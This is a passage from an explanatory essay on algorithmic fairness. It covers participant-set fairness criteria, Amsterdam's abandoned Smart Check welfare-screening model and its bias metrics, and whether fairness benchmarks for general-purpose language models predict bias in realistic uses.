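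An evaluator who sees that a participant's ban on using gender would hurt women could quietly replace it with equal opportunity, but that would take the decision away from her. Applying the ban as written is also a problem if she wanted it only because she thought it would help. The right response depends on whether the ban is a means or a principle. If she wants to protect women from refusal, she has chosen a poor means and would have reason to thank the evaluator for pointing this out. But if she thinks judging anyone by gender is wrong, whatever the result, she hasn't made a factual mistake, and the harm to women shown in the table doesn't refute her principle.

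People's first explanations are a poor guide to which fairness standards they hold. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of Americans, along with computer scientists and lawyers, about algorithms that assess defendants before trial. Most opposed using race and gender, often in moral language, and hardly anyone mentioned outcomes when explaining why. After people read two paragraphs about how ignoring these traits could lead courts to detain more Black or female defendants, support for using the traits rose substantially, by similar amounts in all three groups. Much of the change came from a sizeable minority who, when made to choose between two justifications, said outcomes were closer to their real reason.

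Nyarko and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 100 online workers, in which 21% considered it fair to use race in such assessments. If including the trait made the predictions more accurate, the figure rose to 42% for race, and from 26% to 55% for gender. More than half still did not call the use of race fair, so an evaluator can't assume that accuracy is everyone's only concern.

Evaluators can address this by asking participants again after showing them the consequences of their choices. An evaluator could show participants the three loan models and ask whether they would still ban the use of gender if it meant fewer loans for creditworthy women. Participants who say no would need help finding a criterion that serves their aim. The evaluator should record the ban as the considered view of those who say yes. Evaluators should handle other mistakes the same way. In the 26-person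 study, one participant expected that a model with consistency would also have counterfactual fairness. But a model can treat women worse and still score well on consistency if each woman's nearest neighbors are mostly women. After seeing one example of this, the participant could decide whether to keep both metrics.

Asking people again also has risks. Two paragraphs arguing one side may change the minds of people who would change back if they heard the other side. The evaluator's facts can also be wrong. For example, the loan table assumes that the bank knows who would repay, but lenders never learn this about the people they refuse. Participants should hear the main uncertainties and the strongest case for their original view, ideally from someone other than the bank.

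A bank that defers to people about what they value need not adopt each person's criterion, because participants disagree and some criteria would violate any reasonable minimum standard. More information won't always resolve the disagreement. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compares opinions of "affirmative" algorithms, which are designed to make up for past discrimination, for instance by using different cutoffs for marginalized groups. For bail decisions, members of racial minorities liked these algorithms as much as ones designed to be fair to all groups, while members of the racial majority rated them as badly as algorithms that favor the historically privileged. Panels drawn mostly from one group or the other would probably give a court different answers, even if every member understood exactly what the algorithm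 did.

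## A city's attempt to build a fair welfare system

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam advised on an algorithm that the city meant to use on people like them, whereas participants in the loan studies judged a model that no bank was using on them. The algorithm, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), flagged welfare applications that might need investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it.

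### Purpose and design

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or migrants' children, were falsely accused, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit homes unannounced. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. The news organization Lighthouse Reports, which audited Smart Check, found in internal documents that the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a larger share of those it investigated. The city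 also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature raised or lowered a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56, but it could not reject anyone. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

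Officials chose equal false positive share as their fairness metric, so that people wrongly flagged would make up the same share of every group. They reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that this harm should fall equally on all groups. They rejected equalizing the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (1 minus precision), because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

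### Four metrics for the first model

Lighthouse Reports published results for the city's first model that show how much depended on this choice.

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, (TP + FP) / N | 34.58% | 53.04% | non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate, FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share, FP / N | 13.70% | 17.68% | non-Dutch |
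| False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% | non-Dutch |

Dutch applicants fared better on three of the metrics, but non-Dutch applicants fared better on the false discovery rate, because flags on them were more often correct.

The base rate for each group, p, follows from the last two rows. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by 1 − p, the share of people with nothing to investigate. For Dutch applicants, 1 − p is therefore 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, so p is 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − p is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, so p is 60%.

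From there one can work out that the model found 44% of the problem applications from Dutch applicants and 59% of those from non-Dutch applicants. It was not a strong predictor, since two thirds of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged deserved investigation, compared with 60% of non-Dutch applicants picked at random.

The city's metric, the false positive share, also showed a gap of only 4 percentage points, compared with 18 for the false positive rate. Even if the share had been 13.70% in both groups, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with sound applications and 26% of the Dutch ones. The difference between the metrics matters less when problems are rare, because their values are then almost the same.

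### Where the base rates may have come from

Rates of 47% and 60% are closer to the rate in the city's training records than to the rate in its everyday caseload. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports also says the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

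The difference between the base rates doesn't prove that non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, and 50 in each have a serious problem. Caseworkers investigate all of these applicants, but also 56 Dutch and 33 non-Dutch applicants who have no serious problem. The records then show problems in 50 of 106 Dutch cases (47%) and 50 of 83 non-Dutch cases (60%), even though serious problems are equally common in both groups.

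It is unknown whether this happened in Amsterdam, but it would fit what the city found when it tested its caseworkers for bias. They were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, while the first model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals and men. If caseworkers investigate one group too readily, the records will include many members of that group who had done nothing wrong, and a model trained on those records can learn to treat the group as low-risk.

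### Reweighting the training data

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

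The team responded by reweighting the training data, which means counting some records more heavily than others. As an illustration with invented weights, suppose there were problems in 47 of 100 Western records and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. The team could count each Western record as 1.14 records if it had a problem and 0.88 if it didn't, and each non-Western record as 0.89 with a problem and 1.16 without. Both groups would then have about 53.5 problem cases per 100. A feature that gave only a clue to someone's nationality would no longer help the model predict problems.

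After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. But the city had corrected only for nationality, so men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hilde Weerts, who studied such methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that an algorithm can meet a fairness constraint in countless ways, many of which may not serve its purpose.

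Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, pointed out that the model could still discriminate against women with a migration background. Suppose it wrongly flagged 5% of Dutch women, 15% of Dutch men, 15% of non-Dutch women and 5% of non-Dutch men, in groups of equal size. A comparison by nationality would show a rate of 10% for both Dutch and non-Dutch people, and a comparison by sex would show the same rate for women and men.

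### Narrowing several gaps at once

Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports concludes that, when base rates differ, reducing bias on one metric always increases it on another. This is a stronger claim than the incompatibility theorems support, since they rule out closing every gap at once but don't rule out narrowing several gaps.

The first model's results provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had randomly canceled one in five of the model's flags on non-Dutch applicants.

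| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | After canceling the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 7.9 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.2 points |

Three gaps shrink and the fourth stays the same. All four would have shrunk if better information had also cleared 10 of the 137 people wrongly flagged among every 1,000 Dutch applicants.

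Canceling flags would lower the share of problem applications the model finds among non-Dutch applicants from 59% to 47%. Many people would also object to treating flags differently by nationality. But the wider gap in false discovery rates and the worse result for parents came from the particular correction the city used and were not mathematically necessary.

### The pilot

Lighthouse Reports dates the live pilot from June to August 2023, while the city says it began in April. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them (26%), according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* by the legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt (2025), which draws on the city's final evaluation. Staff then used a six-question checklist to decide which flagged applications to pass on. Applicants could opt out of the algorithm, but nobody did.

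The bias had reversed. The reweighted model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations increased, and that they were hardly more likely to uncover a problem than under the caseworkers.

The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account of the model's performance. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, though the bias analysis was inconclusive. The city had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so it had no parallel results to compare with the model's. Flagging 26% of applications is hard to reconcile with the aim of investigating fewer people, although the checklist may have removed some of those applications.

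The cutoff probably caused much of the excess. The model had learned from records in which about half of the cases were problems. If 7% of applications were actually problems, and the features were otherwise related to problems as they had been in the records, an application that scored 0.56 had only about a 9% chance of being a problem. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff would easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

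Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, the 95% confidence interval around the 22% figure would run from women being 6% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 57% more likely. The evidence for a gap would then be inconclusive.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. Project staff had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The elected city council backed his decision in April 2024. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. Demanding certainty in effect means accepting no bias at all, and no pilot could show that a model has none.

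### The Participation Council

Twenty months earlier, the Participation Council had told the city to stop. Its 15 members were benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives of the people whose applications the model would score. City employees first presented Smart Check to the Council in the fall of 2021 and met with it twice more. The Council's feedback led them to use fewer variables and to drop some that could introduce bias, such as year of birth.

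In March 2022 the Council nevertheless rejected the whole project. It argued that the algorithm infringed citizens' fundamental rights and that using it was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The objection about proportion concerns what the city may do to its residents, so no choice of fairness metric could have answered it. Among 1,000 applicants, the city would process everyone's personal data to find about 30 cases of fraud, even if the model's mistakes fell equally on every group. The city could reply that Smart Check also looked for honest errors, which can leave people in debt, and that caseworkers already read every application.

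The city acted on the Council's advice about variables but continued with the project. In the fraud-detector version of Arnstein's ladder, this counts as consultation. Elected politicians also had little influence at this stage. The Pulitzer Center reports that members of the city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had scheduled it for. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to vote.

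According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a crucial role in Smart Check's development. That is true of the variables, but the alderman stopped the project because of bias in the pilot, not because of the Council's wider objections. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* advises officials to be clear from the start about citizens' role and what will happen to their input. It also acknowledges that the city will sometimes decide against that input.

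The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The municipal decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), explains that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check.

### Back to the caseworkers

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes similar distrust in surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants chose between waiting longer for a human decision on benefits and getting a faster one from an AI system that wrongly rejected more people. Benefit recipients were less willing than others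 to accept the AI system. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An official who has never claimed welfare is therefore likely to misjudge what claimants will accept.

The officials' best argument is that when the city stopped Smart Check after the pilot, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, says that going back was also a decision, and points out that de Zwart's worries about layers of hidden bias apply equally to caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the Council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, constant demands for paperwork and its distrust of claimants.

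The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. In a letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city can't prevent bias entirely because everyone has some. He announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show the outcomes for people nobody had suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked. The city could use these results to estimate each group's true base rate and how many problems its caseworkers miss. But it would have to investigate some people it had no reason to suspect.

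### Failures that participation could and couldn't fix

Smart Check failed in several ways, and claimants could have helped with only some of them.

| Problem | Possible remedy | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data covered only past investigations, with subjective labels | Random checks and clearer labels | Analysts and investigators |
| The cutoff suited records in which half of the cases were problems | A higher cutoff, tested on ordinary applications | Analysts |
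| Officials corrected one metric for nationality alone and demanded certainty about bias | More groups, the false positive rate and a tolerance fixed in advance | Officials and claimants together |
| The Participation Council could change the model but not stop it | A binding decision on whether to build it, before development | The elected council, with claimants |

Claimants would not have learned from being investigated that the cutoff was too low. Better data and a better cutoff might have produced a model that passed the city's test, but the Council would still have had reason to oppose it.

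The case is therefore weak evidence about participation in general. Officials chose the metric and the Council only gave advice, so the case didn't test how well a standard set by affected people would work. The poor result also doesn't prove that the Council should have had a veto. Stopping in March 2022 would have saved part of the roughly €535,000 that the city estimates it spent, and would have spared some applicants a needless investigation. But the city measured its caseworkers' bias while developing Smart Check, and might never have done so otherwise.

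It is also hard to know how typical Amsterdam was, because independent evaluations of AI systems in public employment and welfare services remain rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026). In Amsterdam's audit, data protection law kept Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so the city ran the tests itself and returned only totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

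De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The most serious mistake for such a system would be to overlook someone in need, as in medical screening, so equal true positive rates would suit it better than equal false positive shares. But claimants could have asked for this system only if they had been given a say in the project's purpose, before the city settled on detecting errors and fraud.

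## Evaluating general-purpose models across many uses

Smart Check did one job in one city, so Amsterdam knew which errors to count and whom to ask about them. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write, may help one person shortlist job applicants, another draft an email and a third find out about a rash. Its developer didn't specify these uses and may never hear of them. If the right fairness standard depends on the setting, it isn't obvious how to show that such a general-purpose model is fair.

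### The argument that general fairness is impossible

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, conclude that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses. They go through the main technical definitions of fairness and argue that each one either doesn't extend to such models or is infeasible in practice. Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Group metrics compare rates within a population, and a model with many uses has no fixed population.
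2. Different uses call for fairness between different groups, and hiding a trait that one use should ignore can spoil another use.
3. AI products often combine several models, and fair parts don't guarantee a fair whole.
4. Therefore, nobody can make a general-purpose model fair in every use.

A hiring example illustrates the first premise. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of qualified applicants with long résumés and 60% of those with short ones, regardless of group. In one town, half of the qualified applicants in each group have long résumés, so the true positive rate is 75% for both groups. In the next town, 80% of the qualified applicants in group A have long résumés, but only 30% of those in group B do. The same model's true positive rates there are 84% for group A and 69% for group B. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population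 it might be used on.

The second premise concerns sensitive traits, whose relevance depends on the use. A lender may want a model to have no information about gender, but a doctor needs it to take pregnancy into account, and someone writing an email about sexism at work needs it to use the details of what happened. Combining traits makes evaluation harder still, because five traits with three values each produce 243 groups, and every use needs its own list of traits.

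For the third premise, imagine two hiring tools that each pass half of the qualified applicants in groups A and B. In group A, both tools pass the same people, so half get through both. In group B, the second tool's choices are unrelated to the first's, so only a quarter get through both. Each tool alone gives qualified applicants in the two groups an equal chance, but those in group A are twice as likely to pass both.

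Other definitions of fairness are also hard to apply to general-purpose models. Developers can't simply keep sensitive traits out of the training data, because ordinary writing is full of them. In one example, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If a developer deletes the mention of Portugal, the reader no longer knows why the trip was easy. Counterfactual fairness would need a causal model for every use, and individual fairness would need a separate measure for every task of how similar two people are.

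Standards of fairness to the people who supply information can also become meaningless. A search engine can try to give competing websites equal exposure. If a language model answers a question about roasting coffee without sending anyone to the websites it learned from, they get equal exposure only because none of them gets any.

### How far the argument goes

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems they describe. They also go too far in saying that conflicting group metrics can't be satisfied together, even approximately, in real settings. Bell and colleagues found many combinations of metrics that could be satisfied to within 5 points when base rates were not too far apart.

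The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. A fixed rule can't suit every population, but a language model can be given instructions that describe the town, the task and the fairness standard. The same model could ignore gender when it assesses a loan and use it when it suggests a diagnosis. Anthis and colleagues themselves suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general command to apply the right standard in each context, though they warn that a model that tries this too early could reinforce its own blind spots. If models can follow such a command, the obstacle is practical rather than inherent.

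The argument is more convincing as a claim about evidence. Even if a model were fair in every use, nobody could confirm this by testing every use, because nobody can list them all. An evaluator could still test a random sample. If all 50 uses in a sample passed, the evaluator could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all uses would fail. That could still mean dozens of unfair uses per thousand, and the rarest might be the most harmful. Drawing the sample also requires records of how people use the model, which the developer usually holds. Anthis and colleagues want developers to share this information with outside researchers.

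### Abstract tests and realistic tasks

As a shortcut, developers often test a model on a general bias benchmark, a fixed set of short questions meant to reveal its biases whatever its use. In one question from the popular Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a briefcase and the other in a wheelchair, and the model has to say who couldn't follow the discussion. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, and a biased model picks the person in the wheelchair.

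In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) examined whether an abstract test of this general kind predicts bias in more ordinary writing. They call such tests "trick tests" and want evaluators to replace them with RUTEd (Realistic Use and Tangible Effects) evaluations. For their abstract test, they gave a model a phrase to continue, such as "accountant is". They added up the next-word probabilities of 11 male words, such as "he", did the same for 11 female words, and scaled the two totals to sum to 1. They repeated this for 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male.

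The realistic tasks used the same occupations. Each model wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary customers who do it, and short paragraphs about such a person for people learning English. Lum and colleagues generated 30 or 64 texts for each job and task, and counted a text as male if most of its gendered pronouns were. They then calculated three scores for the abstract test and for each writing task:

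neutrality = average of |p(male) − p(female)|

skew = average of p(male) − p(female)

stereotype = average of p(matches stereotype) − p(contradicts stereotype)

The averages run over occupations. Three invented models and two jobs show how the scores differ.

| Share of texts about men | Nurse | Carpenter | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
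| Model 2 | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0% | 0% | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Model 1 follows stereotypes, Model 2 favors men everywhere and Model 3 writes only about women.

Lum and colleagues compared the abstract test with the writing tasks on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM. The next table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tests and −1 means the order is reversed.

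| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. On all three scores, the middle-sized Llama 2 was the least biased of the three sizes in the abstract test. The writing tasks gave the same result in three of nine cases, the rate expected by chance. When all seven models were compared, the least biased model in the abstract test was never the least biased in the writing tasks.

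Results on the writing tasks were also barely correlated with one another. This comparison included GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, which Lum and colleagues had left out of the abstract test because they couldn't obtain the models' next-word probabilities. The average correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. A publisher who chose a model for its bedtime stories would therefore have little idea how it would do on language exercises.

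An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024), took its stereotype score from a second abstract test, in which the model had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to, for instance whether "he" was the physician or the secretary. The middle-sized Llama 2 again looked least biased on every abstract score, and the writing tasks gave the same result in two of nine cases. The published paper dropped the pronoun test, so its three abstract scores all come from one test.

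Seven models are too few to show that the tests are unrelated. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and an observed 0.57 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. The study shows that the abstract test can't be assumed to predict results on the writing tasks, but it could have missed a moderate relationship.

Lum and colleagues treated the model with the lowest skew as the least biased, even if the skew was negative, so Model 3 in the invented example would rank as less biased than a perfectly balanced model. The abstract test may also be a poor example of abstract tests in general. Few sentences continue "accountant is" with "his", so scaling can turn tiny probabilities into a large apparent bias. If the model gives male words a total of 0.02% and female words 0.01%, the scaled scores are 67% and 33%.

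Lum and colleagues studied only gender and occupations, and did not measure effects on readers. They do not consider their tasks realistic enough for a teacher to use in choosing a model. To check whether wording explained the result, they tried ten versions of the abstract prompt and ten of each writing prompt on the Llama 2 models. The link between the abstract and writing results remained weak.

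### Newer models and small changes of format

Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM are far behind current models. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined a related weakness in 13 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they didn't repeat the comparison with writing tasks. They put the questions from two benchmarks into 22 formats. The formats differed in ways that shouldn't affect how fair a model is, such as whether the answers were lettered, numbered or bulleted, and whether the model gave its reasons before or after its answer.

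For a typical model and topic, the choice of format accounted for 55% to 61% of the variation in BBQ scores, and for 85% to 90% on the other benchmark. These figures sound worse than they are because the calculation compares formats only with random variation between five repeated runs. Even if format had no effect, it would account for about 19% of the variation on average. Tang and colleagues also report that one model's most biased score on questions about physical appearance was 57 times its least biased one. The two scores were 0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the ratio is large because the second score is so close to zero.

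The effect on rankings is more worrying because, in the four categories that Tang and colleagues chart, models often moved from one end of the ranking to the other when the format changed. A developer could therefore make its model look better by choosing a favorable format, much as a vendor could choose a favorable metric.

Tang and colleagues propose observing how models behave in conversation instead. They had two copies of a model discuss a benchmark question, told one copy that it was, for instance, a Black physician, and recorded how often that copy gave way when the two disagreed. Across 8 million conversations with eight open models, some patterns held on three benchmarks. Several Ministral and Qwen models gave way less often when playing a Black, older or female person than when playing a white, young or male one.

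The result suggests that at least some biases are stable enough to measure. But all the conversations had the same form, so the result doesn't show that the patterns would also appear in bedtime stories or loan advice. It is also unclear whom a more stubborn copy of a model would harm. The conversations did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### When equal treatment is the error

Many general benchmarks also assume that a fair model treats every group alike, but it is sometimes correct to treat groups differently. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), a summary of research at the university, describes how Google's Gemini drew a Black man and an Asian woman as German soldiers when asked for pictures of Nazis. Gemini also advised that a synagogue hiring a rabbi must treat Catholic and Jewish applicants the same, which is false under US law.

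Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. They built eight benchmarks that also test *difference awareness*, the ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. Four concern facts, such as what the law allows, and four concern values, such as which of two insults does more harm. Each benchmark has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where the right answer treats them the same.

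If A is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups, and W is the number on which it distinguishes when it shouldn't, the two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

context awareness = A / (A + W)

A model with A = 400 and W = 100 scores 40% and 80%. It rarely draws distinctions without good reason, but it misses most of the ones it should draw. Random guessing scores 33% on both measures.

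Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95% on older fairness benchmarks but seldom reached 75% on the new ones. More capable models had better context awareness but not difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually reduced their difference awareness, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might, once told to avoid bias, answer that neither sex was.

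Tang and colleagues used the same benchmarks on GPT-5.5. The last column gives its lowest and highest difference awareness across the 22 formats.

| Topic | Example of a question where the groups differ | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion (fact) | Which of two countries had a larger share of Christians? | 20–30% |
| Occupations (fact) | Which racial group was overrepresented in a job? | 85–90% |
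| US law (fact) | To which religious group may a synagogue limit its search for a director? | 75–79% |
| Asylum (fact) | Which religious group had the stronger claim to asylum? | 46–68% |
| Stereotypes (value) | Which of two assumptions about people would do more harm? | 14–40% |
| Offensive phrases (value) | Which of two jokes is more harmful? | 26–55% |
| Affirmative action (value) | Which group should get extra help to enter a profession? | 70–88% |
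| Cultural appropriation (value) | Who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet? | 47–61% |

The range of scores across topics supports testing each use separately, since a lawyer and a content moderator would learn very different things about the same model. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the eight scores.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four benchmarks about values. Their method is to ask the model first whether group membership matters to the question, then ask for an answer. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

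The gain can come with a drawback, as it does for GPT-5.6 Luna on two of the benchmarks. The values in the last column can be calculated from the model's overall accuracy because half of the questions call for equal treatment.

| Benchmark | How the researchers asked | Right when the groups differ | Right when they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Directly | 17% | 97% |
| | Again, after a first answer | 1% | 98% |
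| | In two steps | 42% | 96% |
| Affirmative action | Directly | 77% | 44% |
| | Again, after a first answer | 25% | 91% |
| | In two steps | 90% | 14% |

The rows for asking again average the results of three prompts, two with an instruction to avoid bias and one that only repeated the question. On stereotypes, the two-step method helped with almost no downside. On affirmative action, the model's first step classified group membership as relevant in 97% of the questions, when it was relevant in only half. The model then recommended special help for one group in almost all of the questions. The models also had to answer with a single token, which is a word or part of one, so they couldn't reason in writing as they often do in practice.

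A low score on the benchmarks about values may reflect a difference in values rather than a mistake. The answer key for affirmative action assumes that an underrepresented group should get extra help. Someone who thinks employers should never consider race would mark the answers it counts as correct as wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that people with other values may prefer other benchmarks, and want evaluators to state their values openly. But researchers wrote the answers, so the benchmarks are context-specific standards set by experts. The people the jokes are about might rank those jokes differently.

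### General benchmarks as a screening tool

Despite these weaknesses, general benchmarks are worth keeping. They are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and they test every developer's models with the same questions. They can also reveal an unexpected change when a developer updates a model. Lum and colleagues say their results don't make existing benchmarks less useful, and that longer and more complex prompts can hide abilities that simpler tests reveal. Wang and colleagues think that even tests of loose associations, such as between women and shopping, can show where to look further.

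A benchmark can work like medical screening, by helping evaluators choose which uses of a model to investigate. Suppose a model has 1,000 uses and is seriously unfair in 100 of them. A set of quick tests, each related to some of the uses, flags 60 of the 100 unfair uses and 180 of the 900 fair ones. An evaluator who investigates the 240 flagged uses will find 60 problems, compared with about 24 in 240 uses picked at random. But the tests miss 40 unfair uses, so passing them doesn't show that a use is fair.

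Screening with benchmarks works only if they raise alarms more often for unfair uses than for fair ones. If they flagged 20% of both, they would do no better than picking uses at random. The results of Lum and colleagues do not show that their abstract test is better than chance at identifying uses with gender bias in writing. Giskard, a company that tests AI models, similarly objects that BBQ and comparable benchmarks measure how models answer direct questions about stereotypes rather than what they produce in open-ended writing. An evaluator should therefore check a benchmark against a few realistic tasks from the uses in question before relying on it as a screen.

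A benchmark also stops being useful for screening once every model passes it. GPT-4o's near-perfect scores on the older tests did little to show which of its uses needed attention. Running each question in several formats and publishing the range of scores would help readers judge whether a difference between two models is meaningful.

### The cost of asking people about every use

If each use needs its own standard and affected people should help to set it, covering many uses will take a lot of their time. In the study where 18 people wrote criteria for a credit model, each session took about 95 minutes, for a total of 28.5 hours. At that rate, a thousand uses would take 28,500 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person.

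Paying participants $20 an hour would cost $570,000, which a large AI developer could easily afford. Other costs would be larger. A researcher worked with each participant, someone has to recruit the right people for every use, and engineers have to turn the criteria into tests. If the standards also differed across 50 countries, participants would need to contribute more than 1.4 million hours.

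Even with more money, a developer can't recruit the people affected by a use that doesn't exist yet. It could rank the known uses by how many people they affect and how badly an error would hurt them, then start with the highest-ranked. For example, it would evaluate a model's advice on cancer treatment well before its poems.

### Sharing the work between layers

In *Participation in the age of foundation models*, Suresh and colleagues propose a way to avoid starting afresh for each use. They distinguish three layers. The bottom layer is the general-purpose model, and the top layer is a particular application, such as a hospital's tool for summarizing patients' records. Between them they add a "subfloor" for a whole field, such as health care, finance or journalism, where people develop shared rules and tools. The questions at this level are concrete enough for patients or borrowers to discuss,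 and the answers can serve many applications.

If a thousand uses were grouped into 20 fields with one panel each, and only the 100 riskiest uses also had their own panels, participants would need to give 3,420 hours instead of 28,500. The reduction depends on how similar the uses within each field are, because a panel for all of health care might still have to choose several metrics.

Criteria can be reused more widely than test results. The writing tasks showed that a model's score in one use is a poor guide to its score in another. But a criterion such as "mention women and men equally often in senior jobs" might suit both bedtime stories and language exercises, even if the same model passes it in one and fails it in the other. An evaluator could keep a library of criteria and the reasons people gave for them, and rerun the test for each new use. A short session could ask people affected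 by the new use whether the old criterion fits. With 18 people at 15 minutes each, this would take 4.5 hours in total. People may approve whatever they see first, so they should also see at least one alternative and be able to reject both.

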